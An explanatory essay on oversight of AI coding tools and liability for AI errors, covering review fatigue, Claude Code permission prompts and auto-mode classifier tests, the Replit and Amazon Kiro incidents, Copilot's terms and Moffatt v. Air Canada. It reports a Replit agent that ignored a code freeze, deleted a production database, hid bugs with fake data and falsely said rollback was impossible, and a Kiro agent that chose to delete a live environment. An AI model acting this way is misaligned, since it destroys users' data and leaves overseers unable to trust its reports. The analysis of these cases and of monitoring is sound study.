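*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined a software company that gave its engineers AI tools with no spending limit. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a public goal for each engineer to merge twice as many pull requests within a year with the help of these tools. The researchers analysed records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

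Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. In April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. AI may not account for the whole increase. When He and colleagues compared developers who had started using AI with co-workers in the same month, their main estimate was 1.46 times as many pull requests.

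The number of pull requests across the company grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The way the company reviewed code also changed.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
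| Automated review by an AI tool | About 19% | About 84% |

The company came to handle about 310 pull requests for every 100 it had handled before. If the shares in the table apply to those totals, the number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99, and the number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, though this was a much smaller share of the total.

The median reviewer's approvals without comments roughly doubled, while the number of pull requests they commented on stayed at about three a month. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so smaller changes don't explain the increase. An approval without a comment can follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong, but reviewers who had run out of time would produce this pattern.

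After the mandate, AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They also drew about 9% more human comments. The time to merge includes waiting, so it doesn't measure how long anyone spent reading.

The strain is clearer in the slowest reviews. Among pull requests that received human comments, the 90th-percentile time from first commit to merge rose from about 63 hours to a peak of about 114, and was still about 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered sooner, mainly because fewer changes received human comments.

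### Twice the code in the same review hours

Suppose a team has 100 hours a month for review and receives 200 changes, so each change gets 30 minutes. If one change in ten has a defect and a 30-minute review catches 60% of defects, reviewers catch 12 of the 20 defects and miss eight.

The team then adopts an AI tool and produces 400 changes with the same defect rate, which means 40 defects. It still has 100 hours. The table compares three ways to use those hours, with invented catch rates.

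| How the team reviews | Defects caught | Defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Before: 200 changes, 30 minutes each | 12 | 8 |
| 400 changes, 15 minutes each, catching 40% | 16 | 24 |
| 30 minutes each for a random half | 12 | 28 |
| 30 minutes each for a riskier half with 80% of the defects | 19 | 21 |

Reviewing the riskier half works best, but the team still misses more than twice as many defects as before. This supports He and colleagues' recommendation to decide in advance which changes can skip human review, instead of leaving the decision to busy reviewers on the day.

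An automated reviewer could bring the number of missed defects back to eight. If it checked all 400 changes first, and people then spent 15 minutes on each change and caught 40% of the remaining defects, it would have to find two thirds of the defects. It would probably have to find more, because the defects it missed would tend to be harder to catch.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based on a survey and interviews, tested whether developers who use AI for review have less difficulty with the volume of reviews. The results did not support the idea that AI review eliminates this difficulty. The interviews suggest that growing volume may lead developers to adopt AI review, so the survey can't show whether they would have more difficulty without it.

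AI comments on code also need checking. One developer in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* sometimes went to the line of code the tool had commented on and reached their own conclusion. This check takes little effort because the comment points to its evidence, but it doesn't help with defects the tool didn't comment on.

### What a flat revert rate can hide

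The extra code caused no visible collapse in quality at the company. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly, and He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. If the drop in reviews had let through a lot of obviously broken code, developers would probably have reverted more work.

But a revert requires someone to notice the problem, trace it to a change and decide to undo it. In the invented example, suppose developers revert the changes behind half of the eight defects that reviewers missed. That makes four reverts among 200 changes, a rate of 2%. After output doubles, 15-minute reviews miss 24 defects. If developers revert the changes behind only a third of those, there are eight reverts among 400 changes. The rate is still 2%, but the number of defects left in the code has risen from four to 16.

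Developers might revert a smaller share of defective changes. Fewer people have read the code, so fewer can trace a fault to it, and a defect merged last week may not have caused any trouble yet. Developers may also fix a defect with a new change instead of reverting the old one. At the company, bug fixes per developer are an estimated 2.6 times their earlier number with AI use at its April 2026 level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests and 1.4 times for reverts.

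He and colleagues could not tell whether the additional fixes repaired old defects or new ones. They found no disproportionate rise in bug fixes compared with new features in the two weeks after developers merged an AI-authored change. They call this evidence suggestive because it doesn't link a fix to the lines it repaired.

A revert rate also doesn't capture every problem a reviewer should notice, such as code that works now but will be hard to change later, or a feature that runs correctly but isn't what the customer asked for. He and colleagues accordingly conclude only that they found no sign of a sudden drop in quality, and they can't rule out problems that develop more slowly. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with large budgets for AI and many new code repositories.

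### Review in open-source projects

Human review has similarly declined in public code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter in open-source projects for AI research and development. By the end of the study period, 17% contained traceable signs of AI-written code. The number of comments human reviewers wrote per thousand lines fell for all types of pull request, including those with no sign of AI.

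Pull requests with signs of AI use typically had a lower review rate than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so it may reflect how reviewers treat certain prolific contributors rather than how they treat AI code.

In *On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source projects, 79% of the merged pull requests that a human and an AI tool produced together received no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors who owned little of the code got these pull requests approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. This is surprising because newcomers are less likely to know what a change might break. But small or routine changes need less review, and this pattern alone doesn't show that any defects got through.

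### Permission prompts

With an agent, the user may have to judge an action before it happens. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. By default, it originally asked for approval each time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

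Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic figure, quoted in the newsletter Resilient Cyber, was 93%. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users have either bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

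A high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who rejects every dangerous command and nothing else will approve 99.9% of commands. To learn whether users catch dangerous commands, researchers have to know which commands are dangerous.

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. That rate is well below the quarter to a third of planted errors that physicians caught in AI-drafted messages.

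Anthropic tested the same commands on the classifier in its auto mode, a program that examines each action and blocks those it classifies as too risky. The classifier blocked 937 commands, or 89%. These included 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped six commands that the classifier allowed, and both allowed the remaining 110.

The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may explain the drop, but people who click quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 prompts. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own projects at risk, and people might check commands more carefully when their own work could be deleted. Anthropic also sells the product whose safety it was testing. Still, the 13.6% catch rate would have to rise a lot before permission prompts could be considered a dependable check.

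Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Its researchers used a model to grade the harm in sessions that a safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so people doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval.

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, in which a classifier checks actions instead of the user, the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which depends on users recognising which changes are high-stakes.

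### Fatigue or a change of strategy

In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people supervise Claude Code, which The Greek Courier (2026) reposted. Users with around ten sessions behind them interrupted Claude in about 5% of its turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%, which makes the experienced users look more careful. But the most experienced users also approved everything automatically in about 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

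Anthropic interprets the combination as a shift in strategy, in which new users approve each step before it happens and experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. This can be a sensible use of attention, because a person who reads 200 harmless commands a day may have little attention left for a harmful one. An agent's direction is also often easier to judge after several steps than from one line of shell code.

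Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a collection of customer stories, quotes an engineer, Kai, who runs three or four sessions in parallel and checks in when he needs to. For work that touches other teams, such as reviewing a colleague's pull request, he examines each step instead. A company's customer story is a poor guide to typical behaviour, but his rule is good because it reserves close checking for work where mistakes would affect other people.

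But the interruption figures don't establish that monitoring works. The rise from 5% to 9% could reflect more ambitious tasks, which give the user more occasions to interrupt. It also doesn't show whether users interrupt at the right moments, and someone with four sessions running can watch only one at a time. To measure how well monitoring works, researchers would have to plant harmful actions in such sessions and count how many the user stopped before they took effect.

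Fatigue probably explains the testers' results better than a shift in strategy does, because the testers were shown a dangerous command, could have refused it, and approved it. The shift in strategy probably better explains why people who know the tool well turn off the prompts and then interrupt more often.

Users also pay more attention when the question is about what they want. When Claude asks them to approve a plan, they reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for individual commands. A rejected plan isn't necessarily bad, since the user may only want a change. But users can judge a plan, like TiCoder's questions, by what they intend, whereas to judge a shell command they have to work out its technical consequences.

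### Actions that a user can't take back

Monitoring works only if the user can still prevent or repair the harm when they notice it. Anthropic graded its flagged sessions on a scale from 0 to 10. A fully reversible action on the user's own machine, such as overwriting a scratch file, scored 0. Deleting rows from a live production database scored 7. Irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code, scored 10.

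The table applies the same idea to when a check has to take place.

| Action | What the user can restore | When a check is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting a scratch file | Everything of value | Before or after |
| Discarding code that nobody has committed | Only what they saved elsewhere | Before |
| Deleting live customer data | Whatever the backups contain, but not the lost service | Before |
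| Publishing a confidential report | They can remove the page but not other people's copies | Before |

Anthropic describes an incident from its own offices in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the action and asked the user what to do. Without the block, a user monitoring the session might have noticed the mistake within a minute, but the report would already have been public.

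Whether a command is safe can depend on its context. Sending code to a team's private repository is routine, but sending it to a public one may leak it. A prompt that shows only the command therefore doesn't give the user enough information to judge it. Anthropic has since given its classifier information about whether the destination is public and whether uncommitted work would be lost. Users who still approve actions by hand would benefit from the same information.

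### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit. Replit's AI agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. On 17 July, the eighth day of the project and before the deletion, Lemkin posted that the agent had been hiding bugs with fake data and reports and had misreported the results of a test, according to TechTarget.

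Lemkin had declared a code freeze, so the agent was not supposed to change anything without his approval. SaaStr counts eleven warnings to the agent in capital letters. The agent ran commands anyway and deleted the production database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

Lemkin discovered the loss on the ninth day and questioned the agent, according to Tom's Hardware. Its replies acknowledged that it had run commands without permission. One called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part", and others attributed it to panic at empty query results. These replies do not establish what caused the deletion, because a language model can produce a plausible but false explanation for its behaviour.

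The agent also reported that a rollback, which returns the database to an earlier state, was impossible because it had destroyed every version. This was false, and Lemkin wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY that the rollback did work. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually, while Fast Company, as quoted in the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credits Replit with the recovery. The false report could have done more lasting harm than the deletion, because Lemkin would have lost recoverable records if he had believed it and given up.

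Lemkin could have checked the agent's claim against Replit's documentation, which The Stack notes already described rollbacks that covered database changes. The Stack also notes that he had not published his prompts, so outsiders can't reconstruct exactly what he asked for. He told Fortune that he would now challenge such a report. That is good advice for a user who has been through this once, but someone who has just lost a database is likely to ask the agent first, because it is at hand and seems like a good source on what happened.

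Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating development and production databases, improved its rollback system and announced a planning mode in which users can talk to the agent without letting it change anything. According to SaaStr, the agent also gained access to Replit's recovery documentation. Replit's current documentation describes separate databases for development and production.

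Separating the databases was the most important of these changes because it doesn't require the user to notice anything. Lemkin's freeze was an instruction in a conversation, and nothing in the system enforced it. SaaStr admits it had never considered that the preview and the live app might share a database. A newcomer attracted by software that builds itself might not think to ask about this, as a professional developer would. SaaStr also doubts that a planning mode amounts to a real code freeze.

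### Amazon's outages

Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about how much AI tools contributed to several Amazon outages. The first dispute concerns Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and its coding agent, Kiro.

Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that AWS engineers let the AI coding tool Kiro make changes in mid-December 2025 and that it chose to "delete and recreate" an environment. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, a system used by customers was down for 13 hours. The newspaper also attributed a second outage to engineers' use of another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer. A senior AWS employee quoted by OODA Loop called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". The tools reportedly had the same permissions as a human operator, and no second person had to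 approve their changes.

Amazon attributes the December interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role that granted too much access. It says the interruption affected one service, a tool that helps customers track their AWS costs, in one of 39 regions. It also says that no customers enquired about it and that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action. Amazon calls the claim of a second AWS outage entirely false.

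The two accounts of the December outage conflict less than the dispute suggests. A role with too much access made the deletion possible, and an agent with that access may still have chosen a needlessly destructive fix. Gizmodo accepts that a person could have made the same mistake but objects that in this case a person didn't. The accounts do contradict each other on whether there was a second outage, and the public evidence consists of claims from unnamed sources on one side and from a company with a product to defend on the other.

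Whichever account is right, Amazon evidently wanted a second person to check before anyone, or any tool, acted on a live system. Its new safeguards included mandatory peer review for access to production systems, although correcting the role would have prevented a repeat if a wrongly configured role was the only cause.

A second dispute followed in March 2026, over Amazon's shopping site. Last Week in AWS's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* dates Amazon's two public rebuttals about three weeks apart. In the second, Amazon states that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. However, Fortune (2026), citing CNBC and the Financial Times, reports that an internal document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted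 changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss it.

The wiki incident shows a limit of checking an answer against its source. If the wiki page contained the outdated advice, an engineer who opened it might have found that it supported the AI tool's answer. To catch the mistake, the engineer would have had to know the page was old or compare it with the actual system.

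Amazon called both events user error, which may accurately describe what happened last but leave out who gave the user or the tool so much access.

### When the agent reports on its own work

A developer reviewing a pull request can read the code, but a user supervising an agent through hours of work often reads only its summary, and every later check may depend on that summary. Lemkin used test results to judge whether his app worked and the agent's account to judge whether he could recover his data, and both were wrong. Asking the agent again would not have been an independent check, just as it was not one when Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case.

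AI companies have tried to address this in the documents that describe how their models should behave. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, models should express uncertainty when it matters to the user and state any reasonable assumptions they make when they proceed without asking. They should also tell the user when they know a task isn't fully complete, and report consequential actions the user might not expect, along with any errors they made in taking them.

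Under Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, Claude should be honest about what it did and didn't do, how confident it is in its conclusions, and any mistakes it made. It should also be particularly cautious before destructive actions, when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. An agent that followed either document would have told Lemkin promptly about the deletion and not presented a guess about rollbacks as fact.

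Both companies also treat the model's conduct as one safeguard among several. The constitution says that Anthropic and the businesses that deploy Claude have their own protections against misuse, and OpenAI presents the Model Spec as one part of a strategy that includes usage policies, testing and monitoring. These other safeguards are a reason for a model not to refuse every request that carries some risk. They do little to justify an agent skipping a check because it expects the user to catch the mistake, since the user may be approving commands on the assumption that the agent has checked them.

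The two documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but users can't always tell from an agent's report when it has fallen short. An honest model can also be mistaken about what it has done. Users are better protected if they get the important facts from a source other than the agent. The program that runs the tests can send its results straight to the developer, and the database can display its own list of backups. Lemkin could then have seen that the agent was wrong by looking at the list.

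## Microsoft's Copilot terms and the ethics of warning people

Replit's chief executive called the deletion of Lemkin's database unacceptable, but a company can also state in advance that users are responsible for what its software does. The version of Microsoft's Copilot terms of use that took effect on 24 October 2025 made users of the AI assistant "solely responsible" for any task it carried out at their request, and for the consequences.

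### "For entertainment purposes only"

In the same list of warnings, Microsoft (2025) stated, "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only." It said Copilot could make mistakes and added, "Don't rely on Copilot for important advice. Use Copilot at your own risk." Elsewhere in the terms, it told users to check information from Copilot "before you make decisions or act". That instruction is hard to reconcile with the entertainment warning, since people don't usually base decisions on entertainment.

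Users also agreed to indemnify Microsoft, which means covering its losses and legal fees if their use of Copilot led to a claim against it. Unlike a warning that Copilot makes mistakes, which can help people avoid harm, an indemnity only determines who pays after harm has happened.

Reddit users first noticed the clause, according to Windows Latest (2026), and technology news sites reported on it in early April 2026. Tom's Hardware found the clause ironic because Microsoft promotes Copilot heavily for business and has built it deeply into Windows 11. Android Authority compared the clause with a Microsoft advertisement for using Copilot to come up with business strategies.

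Microsoft told Windows Latest that Copilot was for all use cases. A spokesperson quoted by Gizmodo called the entertainment phrase "legacy language" from Copilot's early days as a companion to Bing search. ITPro reports that Microsoft confirmed the terms needed updating.

The explanation is only partly convincing. In its *Bing Conversational Experiences and Image Creator Terms*, Microsoft had already described the service as "for entertainment purposes" and told people not to use it "for advice of any kind". But Microsoft rewrote the sentence in October 2025, less than six months before disowning it, as part of a revision meant to make the terms "clearer and simpler". It added the word "only" and narrowed the ban to important advice.

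### Which Copilot the terms covered

Some of the criticism confused two products. The Next Web's *Microsoft calls Copilot ‘entertainment only’ while charging $30 a month for it* (2026) contrasts the clause with the price of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside office programs such as Word and Excel. The October 2025 terms excluded Microsoft 365 Copilot unless an app stated otherwise, and limited the ordinary Copilot to personal use. Gizmodo also mocked a post about Microsoft 365 Copilot in which Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, recommended asking Copilot for the probability that a product would launch on time.

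Microsoft's earlier terms support the critics' point better. One version applied the entertainment wording to Copilot in Word, PowerPoint and Outlook.com for subscribers to Copilot Pro, a paid consumer plan. In its 2024 terms for Copilot with commercial data protection, a version for organisations, Microsoft left out the word "entertainment" but still told people not to rely on Copilot or use it for advice of any kind, which would have left employees who complied with little use for the product.

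By late June 2026, the latest version in Microsoft's archive of past Copilot terms was the October 2025 text. This suggests that Microsoft had replaced that text, but doesn't show what happened to the entertainment clause. Copilot also falls under the Microsoft Services Agreement, a broader contract for consumer products, which changed on 30 September 2026. In its summary of the changes, Microsoft (2026) lists a renamed Copilot section and a clearer statement of which versions the agreement covers, but doesn't mention entertainment.

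ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, quotes the new agreement as barring users from letting AI services make decisions with a consequential effect on someone's finances, employment or legal position "without appropriate human oversight". If something goes wrong, the agreement lets users recover at most one month's fee, or $10 if the service is free. So even without the entertainment clause, users bear almost all of any large loss, subject to legal limits on such terms.

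OpenAI also says that people use its output at their "sole risk". But according to Windows Central's *Microsoft dismisses a trending Bing-era disclaimer*, it asks them not to treat that output as a "sole source of truth", which allows for serious use. xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, warns in its terms that output may contain hallucinations or be unsuitable for the user's purpose.

### Scanlon's hazardous waste

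Terms that a user has agreed to may still be unfair. The entertainment wording had been in Microsoft's terms since 2023 and still surprised technology journalists in 2026, so few ordinary users probably knew about it. But if a user had read every word, would the warning make it fair for her to bear the loss?

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon discusses a similar problem in chapter 6 of *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). A city has to move hazardous waste that lies near people's homes. If the waste stays, it will contaminate the water supply, but digging it up will release harmful chemicals into the air. The officials fence off the site, move the waste carefully and warn residents to keep away. Suppose one resident hears the warning and goes in anyway out of curiosity, while another never hears it despite the city's efforts. Both breathe in the chemicals and fall ill.

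On what Scanlon calls the forfeiture view, a person who knowingly passes up a chance to avoid harm can't complain about the result. On this view, only the curious one of the two residents has given up his complaint.

Scanlon rejects this view. He thinks the validity of a complaint depends on how good a chance people had to avoid the harm, weighed against the burden on others of protecting them further. If the city did enough, neither resident has a valid complaint, although only one of them chose to take the risk. If the city did too little, for example by putting up one small sign when it could easily have built a fence, even a person who saw the sign and walked past it may have a complaint. The choice matters because a chance to choose is usually valuable to people, and its value depends on the conditions under which they choose.

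He also separates two senses of responsibility. Whether a person is open to moral criticism for what he did is a different question from whether he should bear the loss. The curious resident was foolish, but that alone doesn't settle whether the city should pay for his treatment. A user who skips an easy check may likewise deserve criticism without deserving the whole loss.

### A user who was warned but can't check

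On the forfeiture view, a patient who reads "ChatGPT can make mistakes" and follows a wrong answer has no complaint, because she knowingly took the risk. On Scanlon's view, what the warning enabled her to do also matters.

The city's warning identified the site, so residents knew to avoid it. A general AI disclaimer is like a sign at the edge of town that reads, "Some of the air here may be harmful. Please double-check it." Residents without instruments could protect themselves only by leaving. A notice could hardly have helped the participant in the British experiment whom a chatbot wrongly advised to lie down in a dark room.

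A patient can decide not to use the chatbot at all. She loses little by giving it up if she can phone a doctor the same day, but if she can't afford a doctor, she may be left without any advice.

A lawyer who can look up a case before filing is in a much better position than the patient. The patient could therefore have a strong complaint where the lawyer has none, even though both saw the same warning. It also matters whether the company could reasonably have done more, such as linking each claim to a source or asking about missing symptoms.

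Alex Voorhoeve (2008), in *Scanlon on Substantive Responsibility*, objects to how Scanlon values choices. On Scanlon's account, an opportunity is worth less to people who are likely to misuse it, so people who predictably ignore warnings gain little from being warned, and their complaint remains strong. Voorhoeve argues that a real chance to avoid harm should count for more, even if the person foreseeably wastes it.

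Suppose two users get the same answer, but only the first user's includes a link to a reliable source, and she never opens links. If a link's value depends only on what the user would do with it, she is hardly better off than the second user. Yet it seems fair to tell her that she could have clicked it.

A defender of Scanlon can reply that he judges principles by the reasons people in a given position typically have, not by one person's habits. This reply helps with the case of the user who never opens links, but it makes evidence about typical users more important. If most people approve dangerous commands, as Anthropic's paid testers did, an approval prompt is worth less to users in general than it appears, and on Scanlon's view a company can't treat it as good protection. Voorhoeve's view is more favorable to the company if a user who paid attention could have understood the command.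 Both views lead to the same conclusion about the patient, because she had no usable check.

### Blame for the nearest person

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, studies cases in which a person is blamed despite having had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares such a person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system and its reputation, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

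One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, but the operators thought it had closed because of a control room light, which showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the blame fell on the operators, who had acted on misleading information. Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots lost control. They had little practice flying by hand at high altitude because automation had taken over most of that work.

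Microsoft's clause on tasks Copilot carries out could create a moral crumple zone. If Copilot misreports what it has done, the user is in much the same position as the operators with the misleading light, but the terms still make the user solely responsible. Amazon's description of its AWS outages as user error raises a similar worry.

Elish's concept is useful when a person had formal responsibility without the information, time or power to change the outcome. It doesn't excuse everyone who was in charge when a machine went wrong. Schwartz was the person closest to ChatGPT's invented cases, but he had the training and months of time to find out that they were false.

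### Who can prevent the error most cheaply

Scanlon and Elish are concerned with fairness to individuals, while Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar and judge, argues in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should reduce the sum of the harm from accidents and the cost of preventing them, as long as the result is just. One way to do this is to put the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who could have prevented it at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to take only the precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent.

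These numbers are invented for illustration. A million users each receive one answer containing a factual claim, and 5% of the claims are wrong. A missed error costs $20 on average. Each user could spend two minutes checking the claim, which costs 50 cents if their time is worth $15 an hour. The company could instead automatically compare every answer with its sources, for two cents per answer. Either method would catch 40% of the errors.

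| Method | Cost of checking | Harm from missed errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Every user checks for two minutes | $500,000 | $600,000 | $1,100,000 |
| Automatic source comparison | $20,000 | $600,000 | $620,000 |

The users spend more than 33,000 hours checking and end up worse off than if nobody had checked, because each check costs 50 cents and prevents an average of 40 cents of harm. The automatic comparison prevents the same harm for two cents, so on Calabresi's principle the company should bear the cost of these errors. If a disclaimer moves that cost to users, the company has less reason to pay for the comparison.

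The automatic comparison would also flag some correct answers. If it flagged 2% of them and a user spent two minutes on each, this would add $9,500, which wouldn't change the ranking.

Some errors are serious enough that the user should check as well. Suppose the answers are about medicine doses and a missed error costs $1,000. After the automatic comparison, 3% of the answers are still wrong. A two-minute check that caught 40% of those would prevent an average of $12 in harm per answer and cost 50 cents. This assumes the user can check a dose and the remaining errors are no harder to spot than the first ones.

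It is often unclear who can prevent an error most cheaply. Calabresi suggests that in such cases the cost of the error should fall on the party best placed to pay or persuade others to take precautions. An AI company can redesign its product or offer a million users a cheaper plan with fewer protections, but those users can't easily get together and pay the company to add a source check.

### Why the result reverses for deviations from intent

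Now suppose that the million users each asked for a letter, and that 5% of the letters contain something the user didn't want, like the tenant's threat to withhold rent. Checking these letters against sources would cost $20,000 and catch none of the unwanted content, because a lawful and accurately described threat matches its sources.

The company could hire reviewers, but they would first have to ask each user what she wanted, since she has most of the evidence about what she meant. If each check took two minutes of the user's time, worth 50 cents, and five minutes of a reviewer's time at $24 an hour, it would cost $2.50. The user could read the letter herself in two minutes, for 50 cents. She is the cheapest cost avoider here, even if she sometimes overlooks an unwanted sentence.

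Scanlon's account supports the same result for a different reason. He points out that people often want to make a choice themselves, even if an expert would choose better, because they want the result to reflect their own tastes, as when they furnish their home. The tenant has this kind of reason to decide how to address her landlord.

But the user is the cheapest cost avoider only if she sees the letter before it is sent. If an agent sends it without showing her, only the company could have prevented the harm, by holding the letter until she approved it. The company can also make her check easier by asking her short questions first. So it is reasonable to ask a user to check the tone of a draft she can see, but a rule that she is "solely responsible" whatever the agent does is much harder to defend.

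### The case for disclaimers

A disclaimer can tell people something they need to know. Schwartz had never thought that chatbots could invent cases, so a warning that they do could have given him a reason to check for invented ones. In a few experiments, general warnings also reduced reliance on bad advice, and a notice takes almost no effort to display.

Disclaimers also respect people's choices. An adult may reasonably prefer a quick answer that is sometimes wrong to a slow one from a professional, just as she may buy a cheap tool that a tradesman would refuse to use. She can't make that choice properly if the company hides the errors, and a law that allowed only near-perfect chatbots would remove the option.

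The strongest argument for disclaimers is that they help keep imperfect but useful tools available. The tenant may have no lawyer, and a letter that needs correcting could be much better than no letter. If the company had to pay for every wrong legal reference in a free service, it might refuse all questions about housing law, and she would lose the correct answers along with the invented ones. Similarly, in Scanlon's example, moving the waste harms a few people, but leaving it there would be worse for the whole city.

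These arguments give companies good reason to warn people. They also give some support to limits on liability, though how much depends on whether companies would withdraw their products or would instead improve them, buy insurance or raise prices. Companies have an obvious interest in predicting that they would withdraw them. A flat $10 cap is also broader than the argument justifies, because it covers errors the company could have prevented for two cents as well as errors nobody could have prevented.

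The argument from choice also applies only to people who had a choice, so it can't justify leaving a loss with a third party who neither used the chatbot nor saw its notice.

Little of this supports Microsoft's entertainment clause. Users who took the clause literally would stop using Copilot for the tasks Microsoft advertises, and the rest wouldn't learn from it which answers to check. A warning beside the legal paragraph that chatbots often invent section numbers, with a link to the housing act, would help the tenant more. She could then look up the section, delete the reference, or keep it knowing the risk.

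## Two customers who relied on a chatbot's promise

Whether a warning protects a company in court depends partly on whether the user was entitled to believe the chatbot. A Canadian tribunal that ruled on this question awarded the customer 812.02 Canadian dollars. A Chinese court also ruled on it and awarded nothing, although the chatbot had promised the customer 100,000 yuan.

### Air Canada's bereavement fare

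Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, the airline's reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page with the correct rule, which did not allow requests after the trip.

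Moffatt bought a full-price ticket that day and a return ticket five days later, then applied for the reduced fare. Air Canada refused, and Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation, although Moffatt, who had no lawyer, had not used that term. Moffatt had to prove five things:

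1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care. Rivers found that it did, because it was a business serving a consumer and had to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate.
2. The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading. The chatbot's reply contradicted the airline's own page, and an employee had admitted in an email that it contained "misleading words".
3. Air Canada was negligent in making it. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He cited no evidence about how it built or tested the chatbot, so this finding seems to rest on the contradiction and the airline's failure to explain it.
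4. Moffatt reasonably relied on it. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not.
5. The reliance caused a loss. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare, since Moffatt had asked about the discount beforehand and kept pursuing the refund.

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers wrote that this in effect treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". He rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Rivers's phrase was his interpretation of a vaguer argument, though the trade publication PYMNTS's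 *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that the airline itself said the chatbot was responsible.

### Why Moffatt did not have to double-check

Moffatt could have caught the error with little effort. Opening the link would have shown that the page contradicted the chatbot, which would have been a good reason to phone the airline.

Rivers still held Air Canada responsible for the loss. The airline had not explained why customers should trust the page more than the chatbot, or why they should check one part of its website against another. His reasoning would be stronger if he had considered the link when he discussed reliance, because the correct rule was one click away from the chatbot's wrong answer. But nothing in the reply gave Moffatt a reason to doubt it. The result also fits Calabresi's principle, since the airline knew its own rule and could correct the chatbot once for all its customers.

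Rivers mentions no disclaimer, so the ruling doesn't settle whether one would have protected the airline. Air Canada relied on its tariff, the document containing its terms for passengers. But it didn't produce the relevant part, and Rivers held that it had not proven a contractual defence. In an email discussion among legal scholars, Low (2024) wondered whether the missing term was an entire agreement clause, which limits a contract to its written terms, and whether such a clause would be enforceable against a consumer in Canada.

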